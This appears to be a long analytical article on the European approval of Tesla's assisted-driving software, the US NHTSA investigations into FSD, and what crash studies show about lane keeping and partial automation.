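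Tesla did not answer Reuters' detailed questions. It publicly claims up to seven times fewer collisions per kilometer than in manual driving, according to GB News' *Tesla's self-driving technology approved in Europe for first time*. This figure can't come from the European study, which had too few miles to measure crash rates. Stan (2026) reports in *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* that researchers also found the figures Tesla presented in Sweden and the Netherlands misleading.

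Reuters also obtained hundreds of pages of emails between Tesla and European regulators. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) summarizes those with the Dutch regulator, RDW. In November 2024, a Tesla employee told RDW that the company's leadership would "measure the goodwill" of the regulator by whether testing started that month. In April 2025, Tesla objected to a €365,000 bill for five months of work and threatened to withhold payment until it received an hour-by-hour account. A week later, an RDW employee invited Tesla to suggest how the regulator could reduce its effort.

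When Tesla argued that its own test reports should be enough and that no inspector needed to be present, RDW offered to monitor some of the tests remotely. Tesla also resisted a meeting about its over-the-air software updates. An RDW employee replied that the authority did not want to "dive too deep in technical details" and did not question the quality of the update process.

The exchange about updates is the most troubling, because Tesla can retrain and replace the network after approval. The emails don't show whether RDW examined the process at another time, or that it missed a defect. But five experts on automated-vehicle regulation told Reuters that the friendly tone raised doubts about RDW's impartiality.

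RDW did not comment on the emails, but said that it assesses all manufacturers' systems objectively and independently and that contact with manufacturers is routine. Such contact is indeed routine, because an authority can't test a complex system without the maker's help. Publishing the test results would be a more convincing answer, since outsiders could then judge the work for themselves.

ETSC had asked for such evidence six days after the approval. It sent RDW nine questions, including how accurately the monitoring detects a driver holding a phone, how much hands-off driving slows a driver's reactions, and whether RDW had tested the system at night and in other EU countries. RDW's later explanation describes the test conditions, the monitoring of cars on the road and the check of Tesla's data. It gives no figures on phones or reaction times and does not mention night driving. In a letter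 to transport ministers, ETSC maintained that no public evidence supported RDW's claim that the system makes a positive contribution to road safety.

### Smaller speed margin, bigger majority

The system approved in April let drivers choose a speed up to 50% above the posted limit. France, Germany and Sweden were among the countries worried about speeding. *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026) reports that Tesla and the German transport ministry agreed in talks on a margin of 10%. On a road with a 100 km/h limit, that lowers the highest setting from 150 to 110 km/h.

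Tesla also changed the system so that the speed margin returns to zero each time the driver starts the car, attention warnings come earlier, and the driver must hold the wheel above 130 km/h. Tesla renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving because the German ministry considered the old name misleading.

The smaller margin works like the fixed limits around other learned controllers and shares their weakness. It is useful only if the car knows the speed limit. When the Belgian road safety organization Johanna.be tested FSD in 30 km/h zones, the car displayed the wrong limit in 90% of them. Landymore (2026), in *Study Finds that FSD Drives like a Homicidal Maniac Around Cyclists*, reports that in some places it drove at 50 km/h moments after correctly reading a 30 km/h sign. If the car takes the limit to be 50 km/h, a 10% margin allows 55 km/h, which gives it more than three times the kinetic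 energy it would have at 30 km/h.

In 55% of the zones, the car averaged 44 km/h. That is just within the old margin of 50%, so the smaller margin might prevent some of this speeding. The smaller margin would not have helped on Belgian cycle streets, where drivers may not overtake cyclists. FSD showed the wrong limit on all six the group tested, and the human driver had to abort several of its attempts to overtake. The headline of Landymore's article is much harsher than the findings, since the car otherwise often yielded to cyclists. The tests also cover too few streets to estimate how common these errors are across Europe, but they suggest that a car can drive well in general without knowing local rules.

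Regulators elsewhere had mixed impressions. ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026) describes emails in which some regulators doubted the claimed safety benefits. Others liked what they saw on test drives. Gulf Times' *Tesla faces EU scepticism over automated-driving technology* quotes a Danish official who wrote that the cars "did perform very well in the complex traffic" of Copenhagen at rush hour. Such drives can reveal clumsy behavior but are far too short to reveal rare, dangerous errors.

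A dozen EU countries, most recently Italy, have recognized the Dutch approval, according to Jakobi. An EU-wide decision requires the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the population. Member states were first due to vote in October 2026. After several delays, the Commission moved the meeting to December 15, as The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports.

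Germany, which has not recognized the Dutch approval, announced in October that it would support EU-wide approval. *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that France's transport minister, Philippe Tabarot, said on December 4 that France would vote yes. France had opposed an earlier form of the system, and it has asked Tesla for closer monitoring on French roads. The two countries have about a third of the EU's population, so the proposal could hardly have reached 65% without both.

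Approval now looks likely, but the member states had not voted by early December. Jakobi reported on December 2 that, according to a Commission letter, everyone involved still considered technical changes necessary. The Netherlands had submitted a revised list of changes on November 10. If the member states reject the proposal, the existing national approvals will expire after six months.

*Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (ETSC, 2026) also objects to the procedure, criticizing the prospect that an unelected committee will decide behind closed doors on the basis of a single national approval. Recognition by other countries adds little independent confirmation, because their regulators relied heavily on the Dutch research.

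### Opposing lanes and double yellow lines

In the United States, Tesla needed no approval to release FSD. On October 7, 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation (PE25012) into FSD's lane use and response to traffic signals. Its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths. About 2.9 million cars have the system.

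The reports fall into three groups. Some involve more than one kind of error, so the numbers can't be added up:

| What the car reportedly did with FSD on | Complaints | Crash reports from Tesla | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drove through a red light, did not stay stopped or misread the signal | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entered an opposing lane, crossed double yellow lines or tried to enter a road the wrong way | 18 | 2 | 2 |
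| Went straight from a turn-only lane or turned from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

By December 3, 2025, NHTSA had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports.

The last two rows involve a kind of error that a simple lane-centering system can hardly make, because it follows the lane it has found and leaves the choice of lane to the driver. FSD chooses lanes itself, so it can detect every marking correctly and still end up in the wrong lane.

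An engineer could add a rule that forbids the car from crossing a double yellow line, but the car would get stuck behind a delivery van blocking its lane. A more flexible rule would allow a crossing only when an obstacle blocks the lane and the opposing lane is clear, but the car would have to detect both conditions correctly. It is not public whether FSD has such a rule.

NHTSA is particularly interested in whether drivers have time to stop these maneuvers. If a 1.8-meter-wide car in the middle of a 3.6-meter lane accelerates sideways at 2 m/s², it touches the center line after 0.95 seconds. Distracted drivers in the research cited earlier needed about 0.7 seconds to start steering after a warning, and some complaints allege that FSD gave none. Even an attentive driver first has to realize that the car is making a mistake rather than steering around something.

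Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a repeatable error, like the one at the Mountain View exit. NHTSA understands that Tesla has fixed the problem at the Joppa intersection. The fix could be a map correction, which would help only at that intersection, or a change to the neural network, which might help at many.

The counts alone are not enough to calculate a rate. Many owners who correct a mistake never report it, and NHTSA has not verified every complaint. In its December letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven each month with FSD on and off, which would let the agency calculate a rate. It also asked whether an attentive driver could have intervened in each crash. Tesla's answers were due on January 19, 2026. In June, ETSC described the investigation as still open.

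### Late warnings in glare and dust

The other investigation has progressed further. NHTSA began it in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. On March 18, 2026, it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, the stage that can lead to a recall request. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) counts nine crashes, one fatal, and lists six more recent incidents for review. The analysis covers about 3.2 million cars.

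Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021, and FSD relies entirely on cameras to detect the road ahead. When glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras, a separate function is supposed to detect this and warn the driver. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, this function did not detect the problem or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

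The dashboard lane status that Yang and colleagues studied had a similar weakness. A driver who receives no warning has little reason to expect trouble. Similarly, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) states that the circumstances of the nine crashes indicate that drivers may not have known that the system was impaired or that they had to intervene. However, a driver watching the road would have noticed the glare or dust, so a missing warning only partly explains a failure to brake.

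Tesla started work on an improved version of the warning function on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

According to NHTSA, Tesla also said in an April 2025 earnings call that "direct photon-counting", a different way of using the camera data, eliminates the loss of performance in glare. The agency has asked for tests of this claim and for a list of the cars and software versions that use the method. It has also asked for material behind an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of relying on cameras alone. The document's contents are not public.

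The true number of crashes may be higher than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labeling prevented it from consistently identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. This makes any crash rate based on the same records less reliable, including rates that favor Tesla. NHTSA was still collecting information in July 2026, when it sent Tesla another long list of questions.

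### "NOT comparable"

RDW argues that the American investigations have little bearing on the cars it approved. European Teslas run different software with different functions, and RDW calls the two versions "NOT comparable". The argument is reasonable for lane choice, because a retrained network can behave quite differently at an intersection and European road markings differ from American ones.

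This argument is less convincing for glare. Different software may handle a low sun better, but European Teslas also depend on cameras, and a washed-out image contains little information for any network to use. RDW would need to show that the European version detects the problem and warns the driver in time.

If American crashes are not evidence against the European version, Tesla also cannot cite the billions of kilometers driven in America as evidence for it. Tesla would then have to rely on European data, which in June consisted of 1.8 million kilometers driven before the approval and 24 million driven in the first weeks after it.

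ETSC asked RDW in April whether it had known about the two American investigations and what Tesla had changed in the European version to address them. In its later explanation, RDW mentioned tests in extreme weather, but not glare or the investigations.

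## Crash statistics and drivers who switch lane keeping off

Tesla's FSD has not been in use in the Netherlands long enough to show an effect on serious crashes. Simpler lane-keeping systems have been on American roads much longer, so researchers can compare tens of thousands of relevant crashes. They find that systems that steer prevent a small share of the crashes they are designed to address. The evidence that warnings alone prevent crashes is weaker.

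### Warnings, corrections and lane centering

The early results were more encouraging. *Effects of lane departure warning on police-reported crash rates* (Cicchino, 2018) compared cars that had the warning with the same models without it, using police reports from 25 US states for 2009 to 2015. Cicchino works at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Cars with the warning had 18% fewer single-vehicle, sideswipe and head-on crashes, or 11% fewer after adjusting for differences between the drivers. The adjusted reduction for crashes with injuries was 21%, but it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

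The unadjusted reduction in fatal crashes was 86%, but there were too few of these crashes to adjust the figure. The study suggested that such warnings could save thousands of lives a year if every car had them, but so few deaths are weak evidence for that estimate.

PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) has far more data. It matches nine carmakers' equipment records with police reports from 16 states for 2016 to 2023, which gives 7.7 million vehicles involved in crashes. For lane keeping, it counts only crashes in which a single vehicle left the road, because the data do not show which of two colliding cars left its lane first. A follow-up, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), separates the results by injury. The table shows the reduction in crashes compared with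 cars that have none of these systems, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Equipment | All road departures | With moderate or worse injury | With serious or fatal injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 2% (−0.5 to 4.7) | 5% (−0.7 to 9.4) | Not significant |
| Warning and lane-keeping assist | 5% (3.1 to 7.4) | 9% (5.1 to 13.2) | Not significant |
| Warning, lane-keeping assist and lane centering | 4% (1.3 to 7.4) | 11% (4.9 to 15.9) | 12% (0.9 to 21.2) |

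A warning alone had no clear effect. The interval for all crashes also excludes Cicchino's 11%, but the two studies count different crashes, so they do not directly contradict each other. Cars that also steer back into the lane did better.

The last row describes the whole package, so the benefit of lane centering itself is the difference between the last two rows. That difference is zero for crashes overall and well within the uncertainty for injuries, and PARTS found no significant change in effectiveness with crash severity. By comparison, automatic emergency braking was associated with a 49% reduction in the rear-end crashes it is designed to prevent.

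Australian estimates for lane keeping are much higher, but they are forecasts. *Quantifying User Experience of Lane Support Systems*, a 2026 conference paper by Deylen, Terrell and colleagues, cites a Monash University report that attributes 55% of Australian road deaths to unintended lane departures. The Monash researchers expected lane-keeping systems to prevent 22% of these fatal crashes, which would reduce deaths in light vehicles by about 12%.

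The same calculation with American figures gives a much smaller result. According to IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention*, lane systems could address up to 23% of fatal crashes involving passenger vehicles. If they prevented 12% of those, the best result in the table, fatal crashes would fall by about 3%.

### How a 40% difference becomes 4%

PARTS does not know how far most of the cars drove. It uses a second kind of crash as a substitute: being hit from behind. Lane keeping should not affect this, so the number of such crashes indicates how much a group of cars was on the road. The January 2025 counts give these raw results:

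| Equipment | Road departures per 1,000 times hit from behind | Raw reduction | Reduction after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 228 | – | – |
| Warning only | 209 | 8% | 2% |
| Warning and lane-keeping assist | 155 | 32% | 5% |
| All three | 136 | 40% | 4% |

Most of the raw difference therefore comes from factors other than lane keeping. Equipped cars are newer, and their owners may be older or drive more in city traffic, where rear-end crashes are common and running off the road is rare. PARTS adjusts for factors including the driver's age and sex, alcohol, weather, speed limit, vehicle type and model year.

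Recent model years are a particular problem because few of the cars lack these systems. PARTS assumes that the trend from model years 2015 to 2019 continued, and subtracts it. If the total adjustment for cars with all three systems were 5% too large or too small, on the logarithmic scale of the regression, the estimated benefit would be about 6% or 2% instead of 4%. The confidence intervals do not account for this kind of error.

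PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) checked the method with mileage records from 8.6 million vehicles. Per mile, cars with automatic braking were hit from behind about as often as other cars, or less often. The results agreed with earlier studies, so the substitute for mileage seems sound overall. But total mileage does not show how much of the driving was on fast rural roads, where cars are more likely to run off the road.

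The effect of lane keeping is even harder to isolate because buyers often get it in a package with automatic braking and better headlights. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (March 2026) presented a study of insurance claims for Mazdas from model years 2015 to 2023, which compared six bundles of features and four separate systems. The comparison is useful for choosing between versions of a car, but a lower claim rate for a bundle does not show that the lane keeping in it reduced claims. PARTS partly avoids this problem by looking only at road departures, which automatic braking should rarely prevent.

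### Which crashes could lane keeping prevent?

A police report may record that a car ran off the road but not why. The driver may have drifted while looking at a phone, swerved around a deer or lost grip on ice. In the PARTS data published in August 2026, about a tenth of road departures happened on ice, frost, snow or slush. If half of all road-departure crashes began with a drift, a system that prevented 20% of those would appear to prevent only 10% of the total.

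In the same data, among cars that left the road, those with all three lane systems were overrepresented on roads with three lanes or with five or more. This is surprising because these are often major highways, where lane keeping should work well. The January 2025 study likewise found the package less effective where the speed limit was 65 mph or higher. Equipped cars were also overrepresented among drivers aged 65 and older. PARTS treats the August findings as leads for further research, not as estimates of effectiveness, because differences in who drives equipped cars, and where, could produce the same pattern.

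### When half the drivers switch it off

None of the PARTS studies records whether lane keeping was on at the time of the crash. Suppose a group of cars would have 1,000 road-departure crashes a year without lane keeping, and the system prevents 10% of them when it is on. If every driver leaves it on, 900 crashes remain. If half the drivers switch it off, their cars have 500 crashes and the others have 450. The total is 950, so the measured benefit is 5%:

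measured benefit = share of drivers with the system on × benefit when it is on

This assumes that both halves drive equally safely. If the drivers who switch it off are riskier and would have 600 of the original 1,000 crashes, the total is 600 + 360 = 960, and the measured benefit falls to 4%. Comparing the two groups directly would show 40% fewer crashes among drivers who keep the system on, although it prevents only 10% of the crashes those drivers would otherwise have. Recording the on/off setting would help, but researchers would still have to account for differences between the drivers.

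Far fewer drivers switch lane systems off than in the past. IIHS researchers checked nearly 2,400 vehicles brought to dealerships around Washington, D.C., for service and found lane warning or lane keeping switched on in 87% of them, according to Carrier Management (2024). In a similar survey eight years earlier, the share was 51%. IIHS attributes the increase partly to carmakers' efforts to make the alerts less annoying.

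A measured benefit of 5% would mean a benefit of about 10% when the system is on if 51% of systems are on, and about 6% if 87% are. Drivers switching the system off can therefore explain much of the small benefit in older cars, but not in new ones. If the benefit when on had stayed the same, the rise in use from 51% to 87% should have increased the measured benefit by about 70%. PARTS found no significant change between model years 2015–2019 and 2020–2023, but its confidence intervals are too wide to rule out such an increase.

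Lane-keeping assist may be inactive even when it is switched on, because the car is moving too slowly or the camera cannot detect the lane markings, and the dashboard does not always show this.

### What annoys drivers

Deylen and colleagues work for Euro NCAP and ANCAP, its Australasian counterpart, which had been receiving more complaints about lane keeping. Drivers reported that the car steered them toward danger, took over the steering or corrected much too strongly. One called emergency lane keeping "outright dangerous" on New Zealand's narrow, winding rural roads. Many said they had switched the system off.

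The researchers analyzed 655 tests of 28 vehicles, conducted between 2019 and 2024. In most tests, the car drifted toward a painted line or the edge of the road at 0.2 to 0.6 m/s while instruments recorded its response. They compared a Lexus NX, chosen as a good example, with three cars that had drawn complaints: the MG4, the BYD Atto 3 and the Chery Omoda 5.

Cars that drew complaints typically turned the steering wheel farther and faster. The combination matters because a small, quick movement can feel like a vibration, and a large, slow one like a gradual correction. Systems that brake the wheels on one side produced more acceleration than systems that steer, and they also slowed the car.

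After the first correction, some cars left the wheels turned and headed for the other side of the lane, often with more sideways speed than their lane keeping could handle. A better design straightens the car before it stops steering, as in the earlier worked example of a drift. Several cars in the tests did this, either gradually or in stages.

Something similar to the earlier tar seam examples has also happened with a real car. The car repeatedly made a second correction that no lane marking required, and ANCAP traced it to a construction seam in the test track.

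These measurements plausibly explain the complaints, but the researchers compared them with feedback ANCAP had already received, not with ratings from people riding in the test cars. They also could not reproduce one of the most serious complaints, which was about winding roads. People drove each car through an S-bend at 100 km/h, usually ten times, but the researchers could not separate the system's steering from the driver's.

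### What the star ratings measure

In ANCAP's road-edge test, the score depends on how far the car strays past the edge, so a car that jerks back can score as well as one that returns smoothly. A late correction has to be stronger, as in the European test described earlier. An earlier correction is gentler, but the car will then also correct some drivers who were about to steer back themselves.

The star ratings include one measure of steering feel. A driver must be able to override the correction with no more than 3.5 newton-meters of torque, a limit based on what European carmakers commonly achieve. UN Regulation 79 allows roughly 9 newton-meters. Some of the cars that drew complaints needed more than 3.5 newton-meters.

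Deylen and colleagues propose steering speed, acceleration and the sideways speed after a correction as further signs of a system that drivers will reject. They do not set pass marks for these or for false interventions. ANCAP plans to use the results to advise carmakers. A limit on false interventions would be especially useful, because a car can do well on a test track with only real lane lines and still react to seams on ordinary roads. Testing against that limit would require a set of roads with misleading features.

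### Is partial automation only a convenience?

In July 2024, IIHS president David Harkey called partial automation "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats" (CollisionWeek, *IIHS-HLDI Research Sees Little Benefit from Partial Automation in Preventing Crashes*, 2024). The main evidence came from *Convenience or safety system* (Cicchino, 2024), which examined crashes in 17 states involving Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMW and MINI models from 2013 to 2017.

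On highways, Rogues with partial automation and lane-keeping assist had 25% fewer lane-departure crashes per mile than those with lane-keeping assist alone, with a confidence interval from 0% to 44% fewer. For the BMW group, the crash rate was 11% lower, but the interval ran from 32% fewer crashes to 17% more.

The result for the Rogue may not reflect a benefit of partial automation. On roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, Nissan's lane centering works only when the car is following another vehicle, and drivers seldom use it. Yet Rogues with partial automation had 31% fewer lane-departure crashes there too, a difference the system can hardly have caused. On highways, the difference was largest in the dark, which suggests that better headlights played a part.

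This check is good but not conclusive, because Cicchino knew each group's total mileage but not how much of it was on highways. Suppose owners with partial automation did 50% of their driving on highways and other owners did 40%. The reduction per highway mile would then be 40% instead of 25%, and the unexplained reduction on other roads would shrink from 31% to 17%. Nobody knows whether the two groups differed in this way.

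Insurance claims for Nissan and BMW cars fell no further when partial automation was added to automatic braking and adaptive cruise control. A comparison of GM cars with and without Super Cruise, a hands-free system, found no meaningful difference in crash risk on highways. The possible benefit of partial automation is limited in any case, because only 6% of police-reported US crashes in 2021 were rear-end crashes or unintended lane departures on interstates.

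Low use could hide a real effect, though. In one study of GM cars with Super Cruise, drivers of 28% of the cars never used it, and the rest used it for an average of 40% of their miles on roads where it was available. Across all equipped cars, that comes to about 29% of those miles. If Super Cruise prevented 30% of relevant crashes while it was on, equipped cars would have about 9% fewer of them, a difference that a study the size of Cicchino's could easily miss.

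Newer systems may also do better. Cicchino notes that the Nissan and BMW systems were early designs that those companies no longer sell in that form. GM drivers braked hard less often with Super Cruise on than when driving themselves in similar conditions, which is encouraging but is not a crash result. In the Mazda study, updated versions of the technology had better results, but not for lane centering alone. The BlueCruise crashes suggest that better steering can also make drivers less attentive.

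The same dispute has reached Europe. RDW claims that Tesla's FSD benefits safety. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026) argues that research has found no convincing benefit beyond that of the crash-avoidance systems the EU already requires. The research it cites is the IIHS work on those early American-market cars. ETSC also supports a call by the United Kingdom and Japan to pause work on the UN rules while countries gather evidence.

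The data on early lane-keeping systems justify calling them a convenience feature. They don't rule out a benefit from current systems, but carmakers who claim one should have to provide the evidence, because they hold the usage data that could demonstrate it.

### No crash data separate rules from learning

None of these studies can show whether learned control is safer than rule-based control. PARTS records that a car has lane centering, but not whether a neural network or equations steer it. It also pools the carmakers' data to keep each company anonymous. Tesla is not a member, and the crash records end in September 2023, before Tesla released version 12 of FSD.

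A software update that replaces hand-written steering rules with a neural network offers the best chance to compare the two directly. In cars already on the road, the drivers, headlights and brakes stay the same. Researchers could compare crash rates before and after the update, using cars that received it later as a control group. They would need the software version in each crash and the miles driven with the system on, by type of road. Tesla's version 12 was such an update for city streets, and the mileage figures NHTSA has requested from the company would supply some of that data.
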